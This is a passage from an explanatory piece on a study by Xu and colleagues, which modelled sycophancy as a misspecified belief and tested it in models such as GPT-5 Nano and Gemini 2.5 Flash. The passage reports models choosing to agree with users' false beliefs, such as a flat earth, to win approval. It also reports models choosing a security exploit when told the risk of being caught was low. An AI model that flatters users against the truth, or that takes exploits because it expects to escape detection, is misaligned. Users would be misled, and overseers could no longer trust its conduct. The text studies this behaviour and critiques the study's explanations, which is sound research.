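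For example, suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. A system that always agrees sets θ to 0.6 and infers that users would approve of only 40% of corrections. Its model accurately predicts approval of agreements, but the system never tests its false belief about corrections. If it corrected users in one round out of ten, θ would fall only to 0.55, and it would still prefer to agree, even though users approved of 90% of its corrections. θ would fall below 0.5, leading the system to prefer corrections, only if it corrected users in more than a fifth of rounds. Misspecification therefore makes this false belief much harder to overcome than those in BeanFest, where trying an avoided bean reveals its value.

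Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They prompted each model to maximise a user satisfaction score. The model then chose whether to agree with or correct users who held false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt included the results of the last ten. They tested a grid of 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of each.

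| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Predicted stable behaviour | Behaviour in the final rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Correcting only | Median rate of agreement near zero |
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Agreeing only | Almost always agreeing |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Either | Wide variation |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Neither | Most frequent switching |

This experiment does contain a feedback loop, because each choice produces a reward that enters the next prompt. But Xu and colleagues recorded only the models' actions, not what the models expected from either choice. The results therefore test the map of stable behaviours, but not how evidence changes belief. They also don't show that the models assume the two approval rates add up to one. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the training that is thought to cause sycophancy.

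Xu and colleagues argue that their results rule out agents with correct models, but forgetting could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a system estimates each approval rate separately and assumes 50% for any action it has not taken in the last ten rounds. If agreeing wins approval 60% of the time, the system will tend to keep agreeing and will soon have no record of how users respond to correction. If both actions usually fail, the one it has forgotten will look better, so it will keep switching. The wide variation when both rates are high is also weak evidence by itself, because agreeing is better in some of those combinations and correcting is better in others, so even a perfect learner would behave differently across them. Giving the system a longer memory and asking it directly how much approval it expects would help separate these explanations.

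A second experiment tested deception with a choice between a safe report worth 10 points and a security exploit that gained 100 points or, if caught, lost 100. The exploit earns fewer points on average than the safe report once the chance of being caught exceeds 45%. Xu and colleagues set the models' beliefs through the prompt. Models told to put the risk below 10%, and to rarely update this belief, kept choosing the exploit almost every time, even when they were certain to be caught and the results repeatedly contradicted their belief. Models told to put the risk above 90% almost never tried the exploit, even when there was no risk, so their belief went untested. Both results may show only that the models followed instructions.
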